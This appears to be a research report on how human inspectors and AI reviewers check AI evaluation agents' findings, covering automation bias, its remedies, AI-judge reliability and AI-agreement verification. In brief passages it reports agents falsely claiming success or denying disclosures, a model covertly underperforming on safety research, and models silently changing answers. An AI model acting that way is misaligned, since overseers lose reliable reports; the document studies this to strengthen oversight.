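An inspectorate can also leave the evaluation agents' report as it is and change how reviewers use it. The inspectorate could make reviewers judge a case before they see the agents' finding, show them an argument against that finding, warn them about errors, hold them to account, or give the case to a second person. Each of these changes might help reviewers catch more wrong findings, but might also lead them to reject more correct ones, so a useful experiment has to measure both.

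### Deciding first

Reviewers who reach their own answer before seeing the machine's can compare the two, and they have a reason to look again if the answers differ. If they see the machine's answer first, they may just look for evidence that fits it. But people also tend to stand by their first answer even when it is wrong.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, in which they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it.

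| Found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions the AI got right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs recovered 19 of the 41 points of accuracy that people lost by seeing its suggestion immediately. But overall accuracy hardly changed, because people seem to have lost about five points on the questions the AI got right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. The whole session took about 15 minutes.

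*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of having experts make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Nineteen veterinary radiologists, with a median of nine years' experience, checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings in each. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions alongside the image, while the other eight had to record their own first. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its conclusions from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who recorded their own first.

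For findings on which radiologists usually agree, and for which the correct answer is therefore most certain, deciding first was associated with higher accuracy when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and lower accuracy when it was right (94% against 96%). Both differences could easily be due to chance. If they are real, deciding first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. For an inspectorate that considers passing a wrong finding four times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold falls to one in nine.

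The radiologists who decided first rarely changed their answers afterwards. They changed only 70 of 10,560, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's, even though the AI was more accurate (94% against 90%). They also rated the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

Deciding first did not measurably slow the radiologists down. They averaged 189 seconds per image, compared with 191 for the other group, although times varied so much that the study does not rule out a substantial delay. Radiologists have to study the image in any case, so recording a provisional answer adds little time. Deciding first would add far more time for an inspector who has to judge an hour-long transcript but would otherwise read only a two-minute extract.

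The effect may also be smaller among people who already take the task seriously. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) argues that experiments can exaggerate over-reliance when they show the advice together with the question, because participants have less reason to engage. Consistent with this, the two groups of veterinary radiologists followed the AI's flags about equally often when the finding was life-threatening, and differed mainly on less urgent findings. However, Fogliato and colleagues planned that comparison only after seeing their main results.

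Deciding first could have a longer-term benefit if it keeps reviewers using their own skills. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found people learned more when they tried to solve a problem themselves before using AI. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would prevent the kind of decline reported among the Polish endoscopists.

Keeping the verdict hidden is harder in practice than in an experiment. In the screening programme studied in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could see the AI's "normal" label in their worklist. Some read all the "normal" examinations in the AI-supported software and switched to other software for the rest. An inspector who receives forty flagged transcripts likewise knows the verdict on each before opening it. To make the review blind, the inspectorate would have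 to mix in unflagged transcripts and remove the labels.

### Arguments for the opposite verdict

An argument against the machine's finding could help a reviewer who has time to think but can't see what might be wrong. But somebody must also argue against the findings that are right.

*Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommended an answer with one that only analysed the case and one that acted as devil's advocate. The devil's advocate consistently reduced over-reliance but made people reject more good advice, whether the AI was accurate or not.

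In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found the same trade-off in three preregistered experiments. When a second opinion always appeared beside the AI's recommendation, people accepted wrong advice less often but rejected correct advice more often. It made no difference whether the opinion came from another person or another AI. When people could choose whether to ask for another person's opinion, they sometimes relied less on wrong advice without rejecting correct advice more often. That makes sense if people ask mainly when they have doubts, but the option to ask won't help a reviewer who sees nothing suspicious.

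A more elaborate version is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides which is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people who were not experts in the topics debated. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 argued over claims about little-known developments in science and technology. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge had at most about three minutes of reading.

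Judges picked the true claim 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards, a significant gain. When a single AI argued for one answer, sometimes the right one and sometimes a wrong one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

These results are less impressive than they look. Judges chose between two claims, so guessing would have scored 50%. They started below that partly because the researchers ensured that about half held a false belief about the topic. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the other, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the difference between the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8%. Carro and colleagues also conclude that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant.

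Debate might still suit an inspectorate better than this experiment suggests. Carro and colleagues note that in earlier work it helped most clearly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Evaluation agents that have read thousands of transcripts are in a similar position to those debaters. But an inspectorate shouldn't assume that another AI could take over as judge. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

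An AI opponent might also talk a reviewer out of a correct judgement. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared human and AI persuaders and found that being right helped the humans more clearly than the AIs. Participants rated the AI persuaders more persuasive and reliable, and the AI's messages were about four times as long. If that difference holds in expert review, an opposing case written by a colleague would be a better guide to the truth than one written by an AI, but it would take the colleague's time.

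Some people also doubt that an AI's disagreement is worth the effort. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested an AI devil's advocate in group decisions. One junior member felt less alone in disagreeing with the group, but another saw no point in spending the extra energy if the outcome would be the same.

### Warnings

A warning takes a reviewer seconds to read and requires no other work. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments with students and online participants. Participants decided whether tissue samples showed an invented disease by judging whether each sample had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on ten of the 60 samples, all with the same mix of cells.

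| Errors when the AI was wrong | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (175 people) | 13% | 29% | not tested |
| Experiment 2 (198 people) | 17% | 30% | not tested |
| Experiment 3 (243 people) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In the first experiment, one group was warned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Another group was told that 80% were correct, and it made errors on 20% of these samples. The two groups did not differ significantly, although Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of error is better than emphasising the accuracy.

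The other two experiments used the same general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. It seemed to cut errors by more than a third in the second experiment, but made no significant difference in the third. In the third experiment, people without AI almost never misjudged these samples, while people with AI got about a third of them wrong whether or not they had read the warning.

Participants then classified more samples without the AI. In the third experiment, those who had read the warning made errors on 15% of the critical samples, compared with 24% for those who had not and 6% for people who had never had AI help. The difference between the first two groups was not significant, so this is weak evidence for Vicente and Matute's conclusion that the warning stopped people from learning the AI's mistake. The test also came straight after the AI-assisted part, in a session that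 lasted about 13 minutes.

In the first experiment, the warning did not make people worse at classifying samples the AI got right. This is weak evidence that the warning does no harm, because those samples were so easy that nearly everyone classified them correctly anyway.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act nevertheless requires companies to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets human overseers stay aware of automation bias. The duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision, so a company might try to meet the awareness duty with a notice on the screen. Judging by their third experiment, such a notice could leave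 most of the errors in place.

### What reviewers have to answer for

Accountability should encourage reviewers to check findings, because they then face consequences for errors they let through. The effect should depend on what they are accountable for, since checking takes time and counts against a reviewer who is judged on speed.

In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) varied what students in a simulated flight task had to justify. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. The experiment gives no reason to expect the same benefit from making people justify their speed.

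The evidence on professionals is weaker. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect, although pilots who felt accountable checked more. An earlier paper by Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), also reported results for people who "perceived themselves as accountable". These people may have been more careful to begin with. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, found surprisingly little research on the subject.

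Accountability can also be one-sided, because an inspector may expect blame for rejecting a correct flag but not for upholding a false one. Radiologists in the aneurysm study similarly felt legally bound to follow up doubtful flags. The student results suggest that an inspectorate should ask for reasons whether an inspector upholds or rejects a flag, and should judge inspectors on accuracy. This would take extra time, and no experiment has tested whether the benefit lasts once inspectors are used to the practice.

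### A second reader

A second person can help if they judge independently. In Skitka's experiment with pairs of students, both people watched the same automated aid, and the second person made no measurable difference.

Berger and colleagues studied a more independent arrangement, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks the tie if the two disagree. The researchers simulated this by recombining the answers in their ten datasets, rather than having people work this way. The datasets included decisions by dermatologists and specialists in colonoscopy. In all ten, the arrangement was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average.

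Using a tiebreaker was worse for catching the AI's errors, however. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower than among people who saw its advice, and 17 points lower than among people working alone. When the first person disagreed with a wrong AI answer, the tiebreaker also rejected it in only 47% of cases. By comparison, people who made a correct first choice and then saw wrong advice kept their choice in 80% of cases.

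The voting rule explains much of this, because two people must reject the machine's answer to overturn it. The table shows the rule's effect in an invented example with 80 right and 20 wrong findings. Each reader, working blind, is assumed to reject 70% of the wrong findings and 10% of the right ones, and readers are assumed to make their errors independently.

| Rule | Wrong findings passed | Right findings rejected | Second readings needed |
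|---|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Reject only if both readers reject | 10 | 1 | 22 |
| Reject if either reader rejects | 2 | 15 | 78 |

Requiring both readers to reject a finding produces the fewest total errors. But if passing a wrong finding is four times as bad as rejecting a right one, that rule does worst. Letting either reader reject then does best, though it takes far more work. Real second readers would add less than the table suggests, since people tend to find the same cases hard.

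Berger and colleagues needed a tiebreaker in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. They suggest reserving the most skilled people for that role. Their calculations can't show whether first readers would be less careful if they knew a colleague would settle disagreements.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports how working experts performed as second readers. Their odds of correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from an AI as when it came from a human, so they evidently didn't defer to the AI more than to a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

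The same paper describes the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. The programme found about as many cancers with half as many independent human readings, but the number of cases needing further discussion rose by 38%. An inspectorate that replaces one of its two reviewers with a machine should therefore set aside some of the saved time for settling disagreements.

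### Planted errors

Airports check whether security officers are still catching threats. Software adds X-ray images of weapons and bombs to a small share of the passengers' bags shown on screen, records whether the officer notices, and tells them straight away. Officers therefore see threats more often, which should also counteract the prevalence effect.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An officer's odds of passing a covert test were almost 50% higher for each additional standard deviation in their score on planted images.

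This is strong evidence, from professionals at work, that how well people detect planted cases reflects how well they detect real ones. But officers caught 79% of the real items and a larger share of the planted ones, so their scores on planted items overstate how well they detect real ones. In an earlier study at one airport, officers thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic.

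Scores rose over the four years, but the results don't show that planting images caused the improvement. The study had no group without planted images, and training, staff selection or familiarity with the images could explain the rise. The X-ray machines also had no automated explosive detection, so the officers weren't reviewing a machine's findings.

An inspectorate would have trouble planting enough cases to assess individuals. Buser and colleagues measure reliability as the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between them instead of chance. If a set of cases has reliability r, a set k times as large has reliability

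k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r].

In the earlier part of the study, about 100 planted images gave a reliability of 0.7, which Buser and colleagues consider the minimum for a first indication. Thirty images would give an estimated 0.41. For decisions that affect someone's job, the researchers recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

An airport officer saw about 345 planted images every six months, but an inspector reading long transcripts might see only 30 planted cases in a year. Ten inspectors would see 300 between them, which is enough to estimate the team's average catch rate to within about five percentage points. An inspectorate could therefore learn how well its review process works long before it could rank its inspectors fairly.

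The planted cases would have to include problems in unflagged transcripts as well as false flags, or they would measure only commission errors. If 3% of cases are planted, reviewers spend about 3% of their time on them. Somebody also has to write cases that reviewers can't recognise as fakes.

### The order of the evidence and the missing trial

Making an independent judgement first has the best evidence for letting fewer machine errors through, because experiments on both lay people and experts support it. Second readers have better evidence for overall accuracy, but they rank second because the best-studied voting rule lets more of the machine's errors through. Opposing arguments rank third, above accountability, because several experiments found that they reduce over-reliance, whereas accountability worked on students but had no significant effect on pilots. Warnings rank last because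 the largest of the three experiments on them found no significant protection while the AI was in use.

| Remedy | Experts tested | Followed for months | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Yes, 19 | No | Little, if reviewers study the whole case anyway |
| Second reader | Yes | Only in breast screening | A second reading for 20% to 49% of cases with a tiebreaker |
| Opposing arguments | No | No | Up to about three minutes per debate |
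| Accountability | Yes, without a significant effect | No | Whatever the extra checking takes |
| Warnings | No | No | Seconds |

Planted errors don't belong in this ranking because there is almost no evidence that they reduce automation bias. The four years of data on them support their use as a way to measure it.

The research still lacks a trial in which professionals review long machine-written findings for at least six months. Researchers would randomly assign them to see each finding immediately, to judge the evidence before seeing the finding, or to do that and then read an argument against the machine's verdict. They would plant false flags and missed cases to measure how many errors each group lets through, and correct findings to measure how many it wrongly rejects. Another group would work without the machine's findings as a baseline. The researchers would also log the time spent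 on every case and compare the first month with the last.

Suppose that reviewers who see the findings immediately accept 40% of the planted false flags, and that judging first lowers this to 30%. If each judgement were independent, the trial would need about 350 judgements of false flags per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But one person's judgements tend to be alike, so it would need more. If differences between reviewers account for 5% of the variation (an invented figure) and each person sees 60 planted false flags, each group would need about 24 reviewers. Many inspectorates don't have that many, so several would probably have to run the trial together.

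## What is known about people checking automated AI evaluations

Nobody seems to have given professional evaluators a set of AI-written findings about another model, some of them wrong, and counted how many they accepted. The closest evidence comes from studies comparing AI judges with people, usually to find out whether the judges' scores are reliable. These studies show fairly well how often the two disagree. There is less evidence on how people behave after seeing the judge's verdict, and most of it comes from crowd workers.

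### What the reviewer has to check

In June 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published a joint test of AI agents on office tasks such as handling refunds and booking flights. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes transcripts that record each agent's reasoning, its tool calls, the tools' output and its messages to the user. The transcripts averaged five to 63 turns, depending on the task and model. An AI judge marked each one against a rubric of yes-or-no criteria written for that task. In an inspection, evaluation agents would then condense thousands of such marks into a few pages.

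An agent's account of its work can be wrong. One agent told a customer about confidential risk flags on the customer's account, then wrote that it had not. Another reported seeing a payment confirmation and a reservation page that its browser had never shown, and entered two flights in the calendar. A reviewer who read only that agent's final message would have thought the flights were booked. The AI judge generally caught false claims of success by comparing them with the tool calls.

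As in radiology, reviewers will probably find it harder to catch missed cases than false flags, because confirming an all-clear means searching everything the machine left unmarked. The cockpit results on divided attention apply less well, since an inspector isn't flying an aircraft at the same time. Findings from transcripts are also usually harder to verify than findings from scans, because a biopsy can settle whether a spot was cancer, while two people can read the same transcript and disagree about whether the agent did anything harmful.

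### The third joint testing exercise

One comparison of how AI judges and people assess AI agents' transcripts comes from the third joint exercise of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government AI safety institutes. The first two exercises took place in November 2024 and February 2025. In the third, nine participants, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the European Commission, tested agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the exercise in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (July 2025). The full report appears in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

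In the part on fraud and leaks, two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, producing about 2,800 transcripts. Two AI judges and the institutes' human annotators marked them as pass or fail. For example, an agent that received a malicious request passed only if it refused outright and carried out no part of the request.

The larger judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of transcripts, depending on the language. The smaller one, whose developer claims support only for English, disagreed on 23% to 41%. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, gives averages of about 23% for the larger judge and 28% for the smaller one.

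Some disagreements were about the task. In one case, the judges classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Other disagreements were about the agent's conduct. Some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, which annotators counted as partial compliance and some judges counted as a pass. One judge recorded that an agent had started the task, yet classified the outcome as an outright refusal. In most languages the judges were more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin.

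These disagreement rates are worse than they look, because the annotators passed only about 35% of the agents' attempts. A judge that failed every transcript without reading it would have disagreed with them only about 35% of the time. The smaller judge's 28% disagreement rate is modestly better than that, and in its worst language it may have been no better.

UK AISI concluded that AI judges may offer a rough guide but cannot yet reliably replace people in assessing agents' transcripts. That was a fair conclusion for the two models tested, although newer judges may do better. Human annotators sometimes reached different verdicts on the same transcript, so some of the disagreements between them and the AI judges may be human errors. Seah and colleagues also left out transcripts that annotators found impossible to assess, which removed some of the hardest cases.

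It is also unclear how independent the annotators were of the judges. After feedback from the previous exercise, the organisers kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing the annotators. But Seah and colleagues also write that the verdicts were available to annotators as a reference. If some annotators changed their answers to agree with the verdicts, the true rate of disagreement is higher than the published one.

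The hacking tests show why a score alone can mislead. UK AISI reports that the two models ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so some of those failures may reveal little about the models' ability. Summaries can also contain errors that someone who reads only the summary would have no reason to suspect. In its summary, UK AISI writes that Model F became less accurate at higher temperatures (a setting that makes a model's output more random) and that Model E was largely unaffected, but Seah and colleagues found the reverse.

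### Narrower questions for the judge

In their 2026 test, Baek and colleagues tried to reduce ambiguous verdicts by replacing broad criteria with factual ones wherever they could. For example, the judge had to decide whether an email disclosed any API keys (passwords that programs use), rather than whether it disclosed sensitive information. People then reviewed a 10% sample of the transcripts. They agreed with 99.3% of the judge's rulings on the runs from Singapore and 95.6% on those from South Korea.

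This suggests that narrow questions make AI judges more reliable, but the comparison with the earlier exercise is rough because the tasks and judges also changed. Agreement was also easier to reach because the judge found that agents had met more than 80% of the criteria. A judge that always answered "met" would probably have agreed with people most of the time.

The 95.6% is also the agreement rate for single criteria, and each transcript had about 11. If disagreements were spread at random, about four in ten of the Korean transcripts would contain at least one. Baek and colleagues give a per-transcript figure for the Singaporean runs, where people agreed with every ruling in 91.7% of transcripts.

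In one of the remaining disagreements between the judge and the human reviewer, an agent had to summarise a list of software issues without revealing the secrets in them, but it read only the titles. The judge ruled that the agent had handled the secrets safely. The human reviewer ruled that the criterion did not apply, because the agent had never seen the secrets and the test therefore had not measured whether it could protect them. An inspector could make the same mistake as the judge by concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability that nobody managed to test.

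Baek and colleagues still recommend human cross-checking, especially where the stakes are high or the verdict needs careful interpretation. They don't say whether their reviewers could see the judge's rulings, so it's unclear how much weight to give the high agreement.

Reviewers also can't tell from one set of transcripts how much the results depend on the test set-up, even if they make no mistakes. The two institutes ran the same tasks with the same models but built their test environments separately. On the six Singaporean tasks, the best model finished 58% of its runs without any error in Singapore's environment and 35% in Korea's.

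### How suggestions change the answer key

The clearest evidence that an AI's verdicts influence the people checking them comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), a preregistered experiment with 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations. Crowd workers read quotations from community conversations, on topics such as vaccination in New York, and chose which themes applied to each. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or the openly available model Llama.

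In the New York data, annotators with suggestions took 66 to 91 seconds per quotation, compared with about 54 seconds for those without, though they also had to rate the suggestions. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident, but did no better on test questions that checked whether they had understood the task.

Annotators also moved strongly towards the suggestions. Each quotation had five annotators, and Schroeder and colleagues counted a label as correct if at least three chose it. Majorities of unaided annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested, while majorities of those who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87%. All five annotators endorsed a suggested label 8% of the time without help and 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. Someone who saw only the final labels might take that agreement as a sign of quality.

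This had a large effect on how good the AI appeared to be. Schroeder and colleagues scored it with the F1 measure,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the AI's labels that match the human majority and R is the share of the majority's labels that the AI found. GPT-4's average score was 0.47 against the labels of unaided people and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. Its own labels were identical in both calculations. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

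The experiment can't show which human labels were better. The task was subjective, unaided annotators often disagreed with one another, and seeing GPT-4's answers may have helped annotators notice themes they would have missed. Crowd workers may also be easier to sway than experts. But the higher score isn't evidence that GPT-4 was good at the task, because the people who set the standard had already seen its answers.

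An inspectorate could make the same mistake if it used its inspectors' approved findings to measure the accuracy of its AI judge. Suppose the judge is wrong on 20% of transcripts, and inspectors who see its verdicts catch half of those errors and introduce none of their own. The records will then show an error rate of 10% for the judge. If the inspectors catch only a tenth of the errors, the recorded rate will be 2%. Less careful checking would therefore make the judge look more accurate, which would encourage inspectors to trust it more.

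### Blind and visible checks

Researchers who use an AI judge often have people check a sample of its verdicts. Two benchmark papers from 2026 did this in different ways.

In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on long data-analysis tasks and had an AI judge compare their answers with reference answers. To check the judge, three annotators graded 450 answers without seeing its verdicts. They disagreed with it on 31 answers. The judge had passed 22 that the annotator considered wrong and failed nine that the annotator considered right.

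By these counts, about 10% of the judge's passes and 4% of its fails were wrong. The judge passed about 41% of the tested models' answers on average, so its errors would inflate the average score by only about one and a half points. That is good enough for comparing models on a benchmark, but an inspectorate might care much more about the individual wrong answers that passed. Only one person checked each answer, so some of the 31 disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes. The annotators also had a reference answer to compare with, which an inspector looking for hidden abilities would not have.

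In *HOLogicBench*, a test of reasoning about rules and policies, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra classify the errors in 320 answers. A human reviewer then checked 64 of the classifications with the model's labels visible. Overall, the reviewer fully agreed with 46 and partly agreed with the other 18, but in seven cases the reviewer and the model differed on whether the answer contained any definite error. Wu and colleagues state that their check measures agreement with the model and does not establish the model's accuracy.

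Xu and colleagues also used both methods on another part of their work, in which an AI agent sorted the models' mistakes into types.

| Verdict checked | Machine's verdict visible | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong answer (Xu and colleagues) | No | 450 | 93.1% |
| Type of mistake (Xu and colleagues) | No | 200 | 81.5% |
| Type of mistake (Xu and colleagues) | Yes | 200 | 89.0% |
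| Any definite error (Wu and colleagues) | Yes | 64 | 89.1% |

The second and third rows are the most informative because the task was the same in both. Disagreement fell from 37 cases in 200 to 22 when annotators could see the machine's label and the evidence for it. The researchers had deliberately included hard borderline cases in the sample with visible labels, which should have pushed disagreement up.

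This fits the idea that seeing a label makes reviewers more likely to agree with the machine, but the evidence is limited. The two samples contained different cases, and three annotators shared the work in each. The evidence shown beside the label may also have corrected some reviewers who would otherwise have chosen the wrong type. As with blind review in other fields, only the blind check can show what reviewers would have concluded without the machine.

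### Adding a second AI reviewer

If an AI's verdict sways the people reviewing it, an inspectorate might ask a second AI to check the verdict first. The second AI doesn't get tired and can read every transcript, but language models also defer to what other tools tell them.

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how 11 configurations of AI models looked for security flaws in short pieces of code. Each piece had a flawed version and a fixed version, and the models also received notes from an automated analysis tool. Some notes were true, while others contained false information, either that a missing safety check was present or that a check in the fixed version was missing.

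False reassurance reduced the models' accuracy more than false alarms did. Some models found a smaller share of the flaws, by up to 19 percentage points, when given false reassurance than when given true notes about the same lines of code. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. One model's accuracy on the fixed code rose from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarm pointed it to the right line, where it found the check, whereas reassurance gave the models no reason to look. People also catch false flags more easily than missed cases, so a second AI could share their main weakness.

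The size of the effect varied a good deal. Some models reported flaws in most of the code they reviewed, so false reassurance hardly affected them, but they also raised many false alarms. Liu and Gao tested isolated functions in C and C++, and judging a long transcript may be different.

Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. The best instruction, which presented the tool's reassurances as claims to verify, seemed to raise accuracy by 18 points but failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new code. Having the model check each claim in a separate step, then showing it which ones had failed, worked better. On 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy under false reassurance by 12 points. The gain for another model was half as large and not statistically significant.

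Models may also defer to people. Roy and colleagues gave four Claude models medical images with yes-or-no questions, let them answer, and then presented a false finding. The model its developer ranks highest abandoned a correct answer in one of 13 cases when the finding came from a software tool, and in ten of 13 when the same claim came as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The lowest-ranked model abandoned correct answers in most cases with either source.

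The attribution may not explain the whole difference, because the model had to request the tool's finding, while the radiologist's opinion appeared directly in the conversation. The exact rates are also very uncertain, since the test used only 20 images. Still, an inspectorate that wants a second opinion from an AI would be wise not to show it the inspector's view first.

Reading a model's explanation would be a poor way to detect that it had switched to a wrong answer, because the models almost never mentioned any conflict with the new claim when they switched. In one case, the highest-ranked model first described a patient's diaphragm as normally curved. After reading the radiologist's supposed opinion, it wrote that the curve was gone and cited the image as evidence. A reader who saw only the second explanation could not tell that the model had changed its answer. However, an AI judge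 classified these explanations, and no person checked its labels.

Two AI reviewers may make the same mistakes even if they never see each other's work. Suppose, for illustration, that each misses 10% of the transcripts with a real problem. If their misses are independent, both will miss 1% of those transcripts. If the second repeats half of the first one's misses, both will miss 5%. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other better (an F1 of 0.62) than either matched those of unaided people. The two models came from different companies but seem to have interpreted the themes similarly.

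An evaluation agent's faults may not be random. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Agents that see one another's work could also copy one another's mistakes, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation of a result.

A second AI reviewer is therefore more useful when it disagrees with the first. The two judges in the joint exercise often gave different verdicts, and a person could start with the transcripts they disagreed on. To find problems that both reviewers missed, someone would also have to read a sample of the transcripts they both passed, without seeing either verdict.

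## What the evidence predicts for inspectors of declared AI models

No international inspectorate for AI models exists, and nobody has tested people doing its work. Any account of how its inspectors would behave is therefore a prediction from studies of people in other jobs. Published proposals for verifying AI agreements describe roughly what the job would involve.

### What inspectors would check

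*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into several problems. Some involve concealment, such as hidden data centres, undeclared uses of known ones, and false statements about how a developer trained or used a model. The remaining problem is to check, assuming the declarations are accurate, whether the declared model has the properties the agreement requires, for example by testing its capabilities. Fixed software, human auditors or AI agents could run those tests, and the auditors and agents could also design new ones as they go. Agents have the advantage that an inspectorate can wipe their memory of a developer's secrets.

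Technical work on verification often leaves others to check whether declared computing follows the rules. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for instance, describes how to record a data centre's traffic to rule out undeclared computing, but does not cover that check.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, set three conditions for evaluating another country's model. The evaluators must have the right model, both sides must be able to protect their secrets, and the tests must measure what they are supposed to. Scher and Thiergart regard the first two as mostly engineering problems and the third as a long scientific project. Until the hardware is secure enough, they suggest, international inspectors could watch the evaluations alongside the developer's researchers.

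Other proposals give inspectors a larger role. Article XIII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have an international agency's own officials run the tests, at its facilities or at monitored computing sites. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, would place US and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies. These inspectors might direct AI agents to read company records and flag possible violations for further review. Their job would then be very close to that of the hypothetical inspector with forty flagged transcripts.

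Some of these designs would make a human check impossible. To protect secrets, Baker and colleagues would have compliance tests reveal as little as a yes or no. An inspector who receives only "compliant" has no evidence to review and can only accept the result. Baker and colleagues would release more detail when a finding is ambiguous, but a wrong "compliant" result may not seem ambiguous, so the inspector may never see that detail.

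In nuclear inspection, by contrast, the IAEA workshop report *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) concludes that AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. If inspections of AI models followed that rule, evaluation agents could give inspectors flags and scores but not a proposed conclusion to sign. This would probably reduce automation bias a little, because inspectors would have to write the conclusion themselves, although a page of reassuring scores would make it fairly obvious what to write.

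### How the job differs from those researchers have studied

The table gives a prediction for each of five features of the job.

| Feature | Effect on accepting flags | Effect on accepting all-clears | Confidence in the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations are rare | Little | More acceptance | High |
| Texts are long | More acceptance, unless flags cite exact lines | More acceptance | Fairly high |
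| Inspectors rarely learn of past errors | More acceptance over time | More acceptance over time | Moderate |
| The tested party has an interest in the result | Less acceptance | Unclear | Low |
| A false accusation is costly | Less acceptance | More acceptance | Moderate |

The evidence is strongest for rarity and comes from the experiments on rare targets and unmarked cases. Almost all of those experiments used images, so they provide little basis for estimating how many violations an inspector would miss in text.

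Nuclear regulation, where staff review technical submissions over months or years, is the closest match for the long texts. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues that nobody can easily understand such documents in full, so reviewers have a strong incentive to accept an AI's check. Stein also sees advantages in slow review, including several layers of reviewers, written reasons and no acute time pressure. The experiments give these only weak support. Pathologists with unlimited time abandoned correct estimates as often as hurried pathologists did, and Skitka's pairs of students caught no more errors than individuals did. Written reasons may help more than extra time or extra reviewers, provided inspectors write them before reading the agents' version. Otherwise the record may merely repeat the AI's reasoning, which, as Stein points out, would only look like a review.

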